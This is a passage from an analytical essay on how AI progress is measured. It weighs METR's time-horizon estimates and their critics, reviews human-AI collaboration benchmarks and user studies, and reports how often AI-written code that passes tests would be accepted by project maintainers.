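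This argument is much weaker for recent progress. The best horizon rose from about one hour to twelve in the year to February 2026, which is 3.6 doublings, or one every 102 days. If METR has overestimated the length of half-day tasks threefold relative to one-hour tasks, the true rise was from one hour to four, and the doubling time was six months, close to the old long-run rate. The threefold error is hypothetical, but METR reports a warning from Tom Cunningham, a member of its staff, that most of the longer tasks have no human baseline, so a systematic error in their estimated lengths could misstate how much progress sped up in 2025. METR's study of noise found that 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. That scatter is wide, but errors in both directions don't by themselves show a bias.

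### What half the time is worth

When METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more in May 2026, some commentators concluded that the model had broken the chart. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that this was true only at 50% success, which he considers an arbitrary and low bar. The same tasks would leave room for improvement at 80% and still more at 95%. Marcus sees unreliability as the central problem of generative AI, and a chart of 50% success does not address it. No one has data at 95% or 99% from which to judge whether those curves will keep rising. He compares people who extend the trend indefinitely to parents who expect a baby that doubled its weight in four months to keep doubling until college.

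The measured 80% horizons seem at first to bear him out.

| Model | Release | Task suite | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | TH1 | 92 minutes | 20 minutes | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | TH1 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | TH1 | 289 minutes | 27 minutes | 10.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | TH1.1, corrected | 719 minutes | about 70 minutes | about 10 |

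Between o3 and Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon tripled, while the 80% horizon rose by only seven minutes. The figures for o3 and GPT-5 are METR's, as reported by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. The 80% figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is derived from METR's March 2026 analysis, which gives 76 minutes after a correction that raised it by 9%.

However, the 80% figures are less reliable than the 50% ones. METR fits a single two-parameter curve to each model's results, so the 50% and 80% horizons are not independent measurements. A model that improves only on very long tasks gets a flatter curve, and its 80% horizon can fall even though the model has not become worse at any task.

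Failures on very easy tasks flatten the curve too. The logistic formula predicts almost certain success on a task of a few seconds, so the fitting procedure penalises a failure there heavily and produces a shallower slope. METR showed the size of this effect by treating Claude Opus 4.6 as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this change improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

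One remedy is to fit every model's curve with the same slope. Of the curves METR compared, this version best predicted results on task families not used to fit it. METR's figures imply that Claude Opus 4.6 then has a 50% horizon of about 8 hours and 20 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 95 minutes, a ratio of five instead of ten. Claude Opus 4.5 also shows why the table should not be read too literally. Lewis's comparison of the two models implies that Opus 4.5's 80% horizon rises from 27 minutes to about 50 on the corrected newer suite, while its 50% horizon hardly changes. At least part of the stagnation at 80% therefore came from the measurement.

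This does not refute Marcus, because the present data are poor evidence on whether reliability is catching up or falling behind. With a common slope, the 80% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model, so it can't show either trend.

TH1.1 has too few tasks to measure a 99% time horizon reliably. METR estimates that this would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, and TH1.1 has 228 in total. The number is large because failures are rare at such high success rates. Agents with true success rates of 97% and 99% would each pass all of 20 tasks more than half the time. On 300 tasks, the first would fail about nine and the second about three. Running the same few tasks repeatedly is a poor substitute for adding tasks, because runs of the same task tend to have the same result. Fithian and Drew Nguyen found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs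 were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs had been independent.

The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults. If 2% of them are broken, a perfect agent scores 98% and has no 99% horizon.

The choice of curve determines the result of extending the existing curves to 99% success. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's usual curve implies a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds, and the common-slope version implies about two minutes. The Project Euler study also tried a curve on which the success rate decays exponentially with the time a human needs for the task. With a 12-hour horizon at 50%, that curve gives about ten minutes at 99%.

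People also fail long tasks, so a 99% success rate may be an unfair standard for comparing AI with them. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that METR probably understates progress towards human level by using one success rate for all task lengths, and proposes a horizon relative to human performance instead. Such a comparison can be very unstable, judging by the number in the title, and the paper's author agrees that METR needs better human baselines.

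### A scale with uneven intervals

Saying that progress is accelerating means comparing the sizes of successive steps, which requires a scale where equal intervals stand for equal amounts, as with degrees of temperature. Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. A pupil who gets six answers right out of ten is probably better at maths than one who gets four, but it would be absurd to call the first 50% better. Benchmarks likewise put models in a rough order without showing how far apart they are.

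Lewis argues that time horizons have the same problem, even though hours are real units. He gives the 50% horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 as 293 and 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that 426-minute gain would be a greater advance than all the progress in computing up to and including Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale the gain is 1.3 doublings and looks much smaller, but the exponential trend also becomes a straight line. The logarithm of the horizon quite closely follows the percentage of METR's tasks that a model solves, and the horizon doubles with about every six percentage points. Steady gains in score and exponential growth in horizon are therefore largely the same results plotted on different scales.

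Lewis suspects that the exponential growth in time horizons has more to do with people than with AI. The time a person needs rises steeply as tasks get harder. An adult may recall a times-table answer in a second but need weeks with a textbook to answer a doctoral exam question. If human time grows exponentially with difficulty, a model that improves at a constant rate on some underlying scale will show exponential growth in its horizon.

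His most specific criticism concerns the acceleration of 2024. METR's shortest tasks come mostly from SWAA and the longer ones mostly from HCAST, and progress speeds up at about the point where models move from SWAA to HCAST. Lewis thinks HCAST may show larger differences between models because each of its tasks is a chain of small actions. If a model's success rate on single actions rises from 90% to 95%, its score on one-action tasks rises by five points, but its score on ten-action tasks rises from 35% to 60%. Constant improvement would then look like acceleration once the longer tasks began to determine the score.

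This matters for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which also shows a speed-up in 2024 and is often cited as corroboration. Lewis finds that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, and that many of them test the multi-step reasoning that new models excel at. Both series might therefore share a distortion. He calls this far from conclusive, since he would find the same thing if the newer benchmarks were sharper and progress had also accelerated.

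Even if Lewis is right about everything, METR can still claim that task length doubles every so many days, because that claim is about hours and needs no scale of capability. But it would not follow that faster growth in hours means faster growth in intelligence or usefulness. The possible distortion where SWAA and HCAST meet also mainly affects the older part of the series, since all models from Claude 3.7 Sonnet onward have horizons of an hour or more, far beyond that point. The distortion could make progress before 2024 look too slow, but it can hardly explain the fast growth in horizons since early 2025.

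### Recomputing the horizons

Fithian and Nguyen addressed the uneven intervals with the flexible curve that revealed the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. Their models give each AI an ability score as well as a horizon. To test the models, they repeatedly set aside a fifth of the task families, fitted the models to the rest, and predicted the results for the families left out. Both models did better than a common-slope version of METR's method on all 12 measures of accuracy.

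The improvement came largely from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of their estimates moved outside METR's original confidence intervals. On the flat stretch, knowing whether a task takes a person 3 minutes or 25 barely helps predict whether an AI will solve it. For the strongest AIs, all three methods gave nearly the same curves. The flat stretch therefore changes the estimated horizons of GPT-4 and its contemporaries much more than those of current models.

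When the two statisticians plotted the abilities without converting them into hours, the points fell almost exactly on METR's published horizons. METR's formula assumes a straight-line relation across the whole range, so it seems in effect to measure general ability on the suite and express it in minutes. This eases the suspicion that models made their 2024 gains in time horizon easily by crossing the flat stretch, because the gains appear in ability as well. It doesn't resolve Lewis's objection, though, because the calculation assumes that all tasks separate models equally sharply, which he doubts.

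The paper does not challenge the exponential growth, but it warns that the relation between human time and difficulty could become flat or steep again beyond 30 hours. The reported horizon of a working week may therefore not be on the same scale as earlier horizons.

The other reanalysis, in which ErnestScribbler treated the human times as uncertain, left the doubling time nearly unchanged, although the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3. The uncertainty comes from the small number of attempts, the failed attempts and the tasks that no person completed. Allowing for it made the confidence intervals of the horizons only 14% wider, which fits METR's view that the choice of tasks is the main source of uncertainty. (AI wrote practically all the code for the reanalysis, but the code is public.)

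Agreement between METR's two task suites is weaker evidence than it looks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) counts 155 tasks and 1,707 runs that appear in both releases of the data, so the second is not an independent replication of the first.

Contamination might also inflate the horizon levels. Witkin notes that about a third of all HCAST tasks have public solutions, which models may have seen in training. METR counts about 15% of the TH1.1 tasks as public, and leaving them out changes most models' 50% horizons by no more than 10%. The exception is Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon drops by 40%, almost entirely because of RE-Bench, which contributes just five tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench ones. METR treats the drop as an example of how much a few tasks can affect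 the results.

The next table shows how the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 depends on the analysis.

| Change to METR's analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| None | 12 hours |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as passed | 9 hours |
| Use the same slope for all models | about 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Correct for noise in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Leave out public tasks | 7 hours 11 minutes |
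| Leave out public tasks and correct for noise | 5 hours 20 minutes |

These values all lie within METR's interval of 5 to 66 hours, but every change lowers the estimate. Lee quotes METR's David Rein, who had told readers, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

### Level, trend and interpretation

The doubts about human baselines, noise, public tasks and the shape of the curve mainly concern the level of the horizon. They make any single figure uncertain by a factor of two or more, and horizons could be shorter by a far larger factor on real work than on tidy tasks. These errors matter less for forecasts if they stay constant. If every measured horizon were ten times too long, models would be 3.3 doublings behind where they appear to be. They would make up that gap in a year at 110 days per doubling, and in less than two years at the old rate of 196 days.

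The finding of rapid growth since 2019 holds up against all of the criticisms. The acceleration since 2024 is much less certain, because the unmeasured lengths of the longest tasks and the join between SWAA and HCAST could both have exaggerated it. Extrapolation is even less certain. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable models to the TH1.1 data. They fit the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts. METR makes the same point about the AI Futures Project's forecast, where changing one poorly known number, which sets how the difficulty of successive doublings changes, can move the arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

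Marcus's objection to the 50% success threshold and Lewis's objection to the scale do not change METR's estimates, but they limit what anyone can conclude from them. A horizon of a week does not show that a manager can hand over a week's work, and a doubled horizon does not show that capability has doubled. Witkin's objection about realism partly limits what can be concluded from the estimates and partly challenges their level. Naam argues from data inside OpenAI and Google that the gap between test tasks and real work is widening. If so, Witkin's objection would also count against the trend.

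## The case for measuring the person and the AI together

Harder tasks, better human baselines and stricter success rates would all improve measurements of what AI can do alone. Kulveit and colleagues argue that for most purposes we should instead measure the person and the AI together, by how much more the person achieves with the AI than without it. Most AI use involves a person who picks the task, explains it, corrects the result and decides what to do with it.

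Kulveit and colleagues call the usual approach the "Replacement Paradigm", in which researchers treat a problem as solved once a system working alone beats a human baseline. This narrows what they count as progress. A model gains nothing on such a test by asking a good question, admitting doubt, explaining its work so the user can check it, or teaching the user something. In SWE-bench, for instance, a model that noticed an ambiguity in a bug report and asked about it would get no credit, because nobody is there to answer.

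The position paper also argues that developers aim for what benchmarks reward, so testing whether AI can replace workers encourages them to build systems that do. Technologies that complement workers, it argues, tend to raise productivity and can raise wages. This economic argument is harder to accept as it stands because the paper does not measure how strongly benchmarks steer AI companies, which would have commercial reasons to automate work even if no benchmark existed. The argument about neglected skills holds without the economic one.

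Kulveit and colleagues would keep solo tests, which systems such as self-driving cars need because they have to be safe without human help. They also point out that safety researchers already measure a person and an AI together when they test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

### Why a solo score can't stand in for the pair

If a better solo score always meant a better partner, researchers could save themselves the trouble of studying pairs. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, use a mathematical model to show why it need not. They define the value of a piece of information, v, as the largest reduction in expected loss that a decision-maker could get from it. Let A be the AI's advice and H what the person already knows. A solo benchmark measures something like v(A). The value of the advice to this person is

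v(A | H) = v(A, H) − v(H)

which is the value of both together minus the value of what the person knew anyway. Amin and colleagues prove that the ratio of v(A | H) to v(A) can be any number from zero upwards.

An invented medical case shows how the ratio can become very large. The odds that a patient has a rare disease are 1 to 100, and treatment makes sense only if the disease is more likely than not. A doctor's examination can multiply the odds by at most 20, and so can an AI's reading of separate laboratory data. Either one alone can raise the odds only to 1 to 5, or about 17%, so the patient isn't treated. Together they can raise the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. The AI has no value alone because its advice never changes the decision, but it is valuable to the doctor. If the AI had read only tests that the doctor had already interpreted, it could have been very accurate and still added nothing.

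People also misuse good advice. Suppose the odds of another disease are even and a test result multiplies them by 4, which makes the disease 80% likely. The AI also reports 80%, based on the same test result. A doctor who treats this as independent evidence multiplies the odds by 4 again and gets 16 to 1, or 94%. If the treatment is risky enough to require 90% certainty, the doctor now gives it without enough evidence. Amin and colleagues call this mistake correlation neglect. The AI helps only if the value of its information exceeds the harm from such mistakes.

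Their model also limits the case for measuring the person and the AI together. When the two rely on largely the same evidence, the assisted person never does best. As the AI improves, the best option changes directly from the person alone to the AI alone. Even when their evidence overlaps little, a steadily improving AI eventually does better alone than the assisted person, unless people also get better at using it.

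This argument is theoretical and presents no new data, but experimental results are consistent with it. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, particularly on decision tasks. A study that measured only the pair would not detect this difference.

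Kulveit and colleagues propose an experiment that would detect this. Participants would work on real issues from open-source projects under four conditions: the person alone, the AI alone, the two working at the same time, and the two taking turns. Researchers would record how many issues were resolved in each condition, how long the work took, whether reviewers accepted it, and whether people were right to accept or override the AI's suggestions. They would also test participants without AI before and after the experiment to see whether they had learned anything.

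### The same task, with and without a user

Liu and colleagues designed RealCLI to compare how an agent performs alone and with a user. Both versions of a task have the same starting files, goal and automatic check of the outcome. In the collaborative version, a scripted user holds back about 16 pieces of information at the start and creates six situations that test the agent's behaviour. In one, the user casually asks for a bundle of files, some of them sensitive, and the agent should recognise the risk.

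A separate collaboration score covers five things: whether the user can follow what the agent is doing, whether the user can redirect it, whether it checks its results and recovers from failures, whether it is honest about risks and limits, and whether it leaves dangerous decisions to the user. To pass a situation, the agent must satisfy every item on a checklist. It earns one point for each kind of situation it passes in at least 75% of the tasks where that kind arises, and zero otherwise. The collaboration score is the average of these points. Liu and colleagues then multiply it by the share of tasks completed with the user to get a joint score.

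They tested 33 configurations, pairing each of 11 models with three harnesses: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the research harness Terminus-2. The table shows results for five of them, in percent.

| Model | Harness | Tasks completed alone | Tasks completed with user | Collaboration score | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Terminus-2 | 65.4 | 62.4 | 60.2 | 37.6 |
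| Qwen3.8 Max | Terminus-2 | 44.6 | 51.5 | 45.4 | 23.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Terminus-2 | 52.5 | 54.5 | 14.6 | 8.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Claude Code | 56.4 | 57.4 | 53.5 | 30.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 58.5 | 49.5 | 17.1 | 8.5 |

In Terminus-2, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed slightly more tasks with the user than Qwen3.8 Max, but its collaboration score was less than a third as high, so strong results do not imply strong collaboration. Some of the difference between the models may come from the harness, because DeepSeek V4.1 Flash collaborated far better in Claude Code.

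The scoring also exaggerates some differences. Each kind of situation arises in about twelve tasks on average, so an agent that handles nine of them well gets full credit and one that handles eight well gets none. The joint score is the product of two fractions, so it can't be higher than either. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 58.5% when working alone to a joint score of 8.5%, but it still completed 49.5% of the tasks with the user, so the drop in score exaggerates the change in its work.

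Liu and colleagues also report that 91% of the successful runs with a user failed at least one collaboration check. An agent that handled each of six situations correctly two times in three would produce about the same figure, so the result doesn't mean that agents fail most checks.

The results for particular kinds of behaviour are more informative. Agents followed a series of changing requests in 98.8% of cases, but kept to a constraint from earlier in the conversation in only 54.4% and handled conflicting instructions properly in 29.3%. When they broke an earlier constraint, the fault was usually in the finished files. In about half of the cases where the checks also covered the conversation, everything the agent had said about the constraint was correct. For example, a developer might ask at the start that existing usernames stay valid, and the agent might acknowledge the request but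 later make a change that locks some users out.

Claude Opus 4.8 graded the collaboration checks and GLM-5.3 simulated the user, although both were also among the models tested. A third of the checks draw on the state of the files, which makes it harder for the judge to favour particular models. The rest depend on how the judge interprets the conversation.

### Professionals and their own work

*KOLAB* (Hayati, Setiani and colleagues, 2026) studied real users, recording the screens of 50 professionals from 40 occupations, including architects, lawyers, film editors and engineers, for 115 hours in all. Everyone brought problems from their own work, planned the steps in advance and worked with Claude in two sessions of about an hour each. Participants could also use their usual software and other AI tools.

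Afterwards, the participants rated the quality of the output and the collaboration for each step from 1 to 5, and gave reasons. An architect gave Claude a 4 on both for summarising a client's brief, but only a 2 for how smoothly the interaction went. A sound designer gave it a 1 on both for a step in which it was supposed to analyse a promotional video but ran out of time. The designer had waited almost 20 minutes and had finished most of the other work in the meantime.

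Two annotators then reviewed the recordings to see what happened to the AI's contributions. People used 65.9% of them unchanged, modified 19.1% and rejected 15.0%. Many of these decisions did not appear in the chat. One architect took a floor plan from Claude and rebuilt the walls in Revit, a design program, where Claude could not see the work. The architect kept the layout of zones but corrected how people would move between the lobby and the storage area.

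Participants mostly rated the collaboration favourably, giving it a 5 for 54.9% of the rated steps and a 4 for another 29.7%. These ratings do not measure uplift, because nobody did the same work without AI. Participants only estimated how long that would have taken, and METR's trial showed how wrong such estimates can be. Most of the 50 participants also described themselves as very familiar with generative AI, so beginners might have had a harder time.

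Still, a model that could watch the recordings and supply the ratings would be useful, and Hayati and colleagues tested six. By average error, all six did worse than a rule that guesses 5 every time. GPT-6 Astra came closest to the professionals' ranking of the steps, but its correlation for collaboration was only 0.38, so for now researchers have to ask the person how the work went.

### A puzzle for two

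Ratings show that a collaboration went badly, but not always why. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley designed a task to isolate one possible cause, a lack of common ground. Common ground is the knowledge and assumptions that two partners share and know they share.

The partners, a Helper and a Worker, use text chat to build a pattern of four tiles. Only the Helper can see the target pattern, and only the Worker can see the 24 available tiles, many of which look alike. The AI can take either role. In one of the two versions, the Helper also receives pictures of the Worker's progress. After a practice round, the partners solve four puzzles that use the same four tiles in new arrangements. A pair that has agreed on what "the spiral" means should therefore need fewer words and make fewer mistakes in later puzzles.

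To validate the benchmark, the researchers recruited 40 people to play with GPT-4.1 and compared the results with earlier studies of human pairs. As expected, pairs solved more puzzles when the Helper could see the Worker's progress, and under that condition human Helpers used fewer words over time. But accuracy did not improve with practice. Without the pictures, people normally ask more questions and correct each other more often to make up for what they can't see, but the pairs with GPT-4.1 did less of both.

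The chat logs contain a possible explanation. When a person asked whether a tile was in the right place, the model replied that it could not see the board and went on to the next instruction. Another person had to tell it to rotate a tile by 90 degrees, then repeat the correction for the same tile in the next puzzle. People adapted more than the model did, picking up its identification numbers for tiles even though the numbers were hard to remember.

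GPT-4.1 is well behind current models, so its failures are weak evidence about AI in late 2026. The study also had no control group of human pairs using the same chat program, so it can't rule out that the program or the puzzles caused some of the departures from the expected pattern.

### When a model plays the user

Simulated users are cheap, available at any hour and able to repeat a task hundreds of times. Two studies have compared them with people on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks for AI agents. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) tested 31 simulated users and 451 people on the same 165 tasks with the same agent. The simulated users were more alike and more cooperative than the people. They gave more information at the start and pushed back less when something went wrong, which in some cases changed whether the agent succeeded. The models tested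 as judges also often rated the agent more favourably than people did.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared simulated users with real participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. An agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user, enough to reverse the order of many closely matched agents. Simulation underestimated agents on hard tasks and overestimated them on moderately difficult ones, so no single correction would fix the scores. It was least faithful for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. A developer who relied on it could release an agent that works worse for these users and not find out until they complained.

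RealCLI's scripts remove some of this variation because they fix what the user knows and the exact wording of the test situations. In the runs that Liu and colleagues audited, the simulated user avoided harmful departures from its script 98% of the time. However, the audit can't show that a person would have behaved the same way.

Simulated users are therefore reasonable for comparing many versions of an agent before people try them. Kulveit and colleagues give them this role in the second of three stages, after solo benchmarks and before tests with real participants.

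### What usage logs can add

Companies already hold records of millions of people using AI for tasks they chose themselves. Anthropic's Economic Index uses software to sort records of work with Claude into automation, where the person hands over a task, and augmentation, where the person and the AI work through it together. Kulveit and colleagues cite a recent edition that puts augmentation at 52%, up from 47% in 2025.

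This only weakly supports the claim that AI mostly works with people, since it is a bare majority on one company's products. Researchers can also use logs to track which tasks people bring, how often they correct the AI and how these habits change over the years, which they can't do in a laboratory study with a few dozen participants.

However, these shares measure how people use Claude and are weak evidence of what it can do. Suppose people automate 53 tasks with Claude in one year and work jointly with it on 47. The next year they automate 159 and work jointly on 172. The share of joint work, or augmentation, has risen from 47% to 52%, although automation has tripled. The model might have become much better at working alone, or no better. A change in price, a new product or different customers could also move the shares.

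The Index also reports the longest tasks that users complete successfully in real sessions. This resembles METR's time horizon, but Kulveit and colleagues note that it measures something different, because users choose tasks that suit the AI, correct its output and do parts of the job themselves. The maximum could therefore rise because models improve or because users become more skilful.

Chat logs also leave out what users do outside the chat. Hayati and colleagues found that models were worse at recognising which contributions people had rejected when given only the chat records than when given the video. A user who gives up on an answer and does the work in another program may look identical in the log to a satisfied one.

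### High scores and unhappy users

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. In a survey of its reception, thezvi reports that Epoch AI placed it level with Anthropic's leading model, Fable, on the Epoch Capabilities Index. It was the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, but it needed a special harness to do so and scored 70.3% with the standard one.

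Most of the feedback thezvi collected was nevertheless negative. A common complaint was that Astra could solve extremely hard problems but had trouble working out what the user wanted. Every, a company whose 30-person team tries new models on its own work, wrote, "No one on our team loved Astra 6.2." Its programmers found that the model stopped too early when they asked it to build something from start to finish. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the models very smart but conceded that the company had more to do to make them "nice to work with".

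Other users were delighted, especially those working on difficult mathematics or clearly defined problems. Several avoided talking to Astra and had a Claude model pass it tasks instead. If their experience is typical, Astra works well when another AI directs it but is frustrating for people to use directly, and a single capability score would not show that difference.

All of this is anecdotal. One commentator gathered reactions from people who chose to post them, and those people did not attempt the same tasks or compare models blind. The instructions may also have caused some of the trouble. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports OpenAI's statement that Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. OpenAI advises developers to state the outcome they want and which decisions they wish to make themselves.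 That might prevent some of the early stopping, but users would have to work harder to make themselves understood, and a test of the pair would count that effort against the result.

### Slow, costly and dependent on the people

The main objection to studying a person and an AI together is practical. An automatic benchmark can test a new model overnight, while a study with people requires researchers to get ethical approval, recruit and pay participants, and analyse the data, and its result depends on who took part.

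Paying participants need not be prohibitively expensive. Poelitz and colleagues paid £12.50 an hour for sessions of up to half an hour, so their 40 participants cost about £250. Hayati and colleagues paid $100 to each of 50 professionals, or $5,000 before bonuses. The researchers' time is probably the greater expense, since they had to work through 115 hours of recordings. Kulveit and colleagues suggest shared platforms to spread such costs, and point to clinical trials, where specialised firms recruit participants quickly. They would also reserve full studies for systems close to release, so most new versions of a model would not need one.

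A more serious problem is that studies can lag behind new models. The model in the puzzle study was already old when the study appeared in February 2026. Kolab shows that researchers can publish sooner, since most of its participants used Claude Sonnet 5.5, which was still new when the paper came out in October. But a randomized trial of working speed, with enough people and tasks to detect a modest effect, takes longer than recording people at work.

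Good study design can reduce the influence of individual differences. Suppose one programmer usually needs 20 minutes for a job and another needs an hour. If only the first has AI, the threefold difference between them will hide an AI effect of 20%. If both do some jobs with AI and some without, in random order, each programmer's results with AI can be compared with their own results without it. Skill at using AI is harder to account for, because people may improve between one study and the next. Including an older model in each new study would help separate progress in the AI from progress in its users.

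Researchers should not try to remove every difference between people, because some of those differences are themselves findings. In Kolab, people doing legal work modified 41% of the AI's contributions before using them, compared with at most 22% in any other field. An AI that saves a marketing specialist an hour might save a lawyer much less if the lawyer has to rewrite its output. An average across all professionals would hide this difference.

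## Does work that passes the tests count as finished?

The professionals in the Kolab study could correct or reject what the AI gave them, but most coding benchmarks rely on tests alone. A project's maintainers might still reject a change that passes every test, and METR has twice measured how often they would.

### What tests check and what they leave out

One task METR used was to write a function that extracts part of a text without splitting characters such as the family emoji, which computers store as several joined symbols. The human solution, in the JavaScript library stdlib-js, came with 26 test cases. In one, the text is a tulip, a family and a pointing hand, and the function must return the whole family as the second character. Others cover negative positions, Hindi and Chinese text, and an empty string.

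An AI agent's version of this function also checked that its arguments had the right type, which the human version did not. No test case supplies an argument of the wrong type, so the tests can't show whether the extra checks are an improvement or clutter. The tests also don't show whether the programmer documented the function, followed the project's formatting rules, copied existing code, or wrote new tests to catch later mistakes. Maintainers, who look after a project and decide what goes into it, care about all of this because they may have to work with the code for years.

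### Eighteen issues from two projects

In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* compared the two standards on 18 issues from the trial in which AI had slowed experienced developers down. Fifteen came from stdlib-js and three from Hypothesis, a Python testing tool. The maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each issue, with an average of 1.3 hours. METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the code from before each fix. The agent could read and edit files and run commands through a basic harness, but it did not see the tests.

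The model passed the tests in 38% of its attempts, give or take 19 percentage points. METR's formula gives a similar expected success rate, about 44% for tasks that take 1.3 hours, assuming a horizon of 60 minutes and a typical slope. Judged by tests alone, these real issues were therefore about as hard for the model as METR's artificial tasks.

METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of the agent's changes as a maintainer would, leaving out runs in which the agent had found the human solution on GitHub. None of the 15 could be merged into the project without further work.

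| Problem | In the 11 changes that failed the tests | In the 4 that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function wrong or missing | 100% | 25% |
| Too few new tests | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other faults in code quality | 64% | 50% |

The changes that passed had much the same faults as those that failed, except in the core function. Four changes are too few for fine comparisons, but nothing in the table suggests that an agent that gets the core function right also does the rest of the work properly.

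METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make one of the agent's changes fit to merge, or 26 minutes if the change had already passed the tests. The second figure is a third of the time the maintainers had needed for the whole job. None of the 15 changes counted as finished work, but they might still have saved a good deal of time as first drafts, at least where the code functioned correctly and the developer could find the remaining faults quickly. METR's staff made the time estimates by comparing each change with the human-written one, and METR calls them very rough.

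Both projects also have stricter standards than most software, and METR had spent only a few hours on the agent's instructions. The model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out in February 2025, and the best time horizon grew about twelvefold in the following year, so the zero result doesn't show what current agents can do.

### Would a maintainer merge it?

For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026), METR recruited four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written changes for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. (A PR, or pull request, is a change that someone submits for a project to accept.) The changes came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025). The maintainers reviewed them on GitHub, as they would in normal work, and METR did not tell them who had written each change.

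METR also mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so some of their rejections reflect personal judgment or the artificial setting. METR corrects for this by dividing every model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%.

METR's counts imply that the five models passed the tests on about 56% of the tasks and that the maintainers would have merged a change for about 21%, or 31% after the correction. On average, the acceptance rate was 35 percentage points below the test score before the correction and 24 points below it after.

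METR helped the AI by asking the maintainers to overlook missing tests, the most common fault in the 2025 comparison. But the agents were at a disadvantage because they had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a change after a review. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the old human changes, which would make 68% too high a baseline. METR therefore doesn't claim that agents can't meet the maintainers' standards, and it expects that better instructions would solve many of the problems.

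Some of the rejections were about style, but The Decoder points out that many were for functional errors, where the change passed the tests without fixing the bug. Other researchers found the same weakness by running more tests. *Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering*, a position paper of June 2026 by Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, cites a study in which 7.8% of the changes that passed SWE-bench failed other tests written by the projects' developers. In 29.6% of cases the program behaved differently from the human version, which doesn't necessarily mean it was wrong.

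Maintainers' reasons for rejecting changes varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than its predecessor, but maintainers also found functional errors in more of the changes that passed. On many tasks, Claude Opus 4 passed tests that the previous model had failed, but its code was untidy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved the quality of the code, which the tests do not measure.

METR also found that the corrected acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score (standard error 5.5 points), but it considers this weak evidence. When METR included only the models that were the best of their time, the difference fell to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1), and for one of the three projects, scikit-learn, the acceptance rate rose faster than the test score.

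Another reason for caution is that the gap between the share of tasks where a model passes the tests and the share where maintainers would accept its change can grow just because models pass more often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed the tests on 32% of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 66%. If maintainers had accepted 55% of the passing changes from both, the share of tasks with an acceptable change would have risen from 18% to 36%, and the gap would have grown from 14 points to 30, or by about 12 points a year. The gap that METR measured grew more slowly than this, so the study does not show that maintainers would accept a shrinking share of the work that passes.

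Agents look somewhat better in records of real projects. Gorinova and colleagues cite a dataset of 456,000 pull requests by coding agents. Projects accepted between 35% and 64% of them, depending on the agent. These rates are not directly comparable with METR's, because people choose which jobs to give an agent and can discard its worst attempts before anyone else sees them.

Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, has tried to build the maintainer's judgment into a benchmark called FrontierCode, which appeared in June 2026. According to AI Beat (2026), more than 20 open-source maintainers each spent over 40 hours on its tasks. For every task, a maintainer of the project listed the criteria a change must meet before they would merge it. These include whether the change works and whether it breaks anything else. Unlike a panel of four reviewers, the list can be reused for each new model,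 but it can include only the faults the maintainer anticipated.

### Tests that reject correct work

Tests can also fail a change that works, as OpenAI found in its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had trouble with, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

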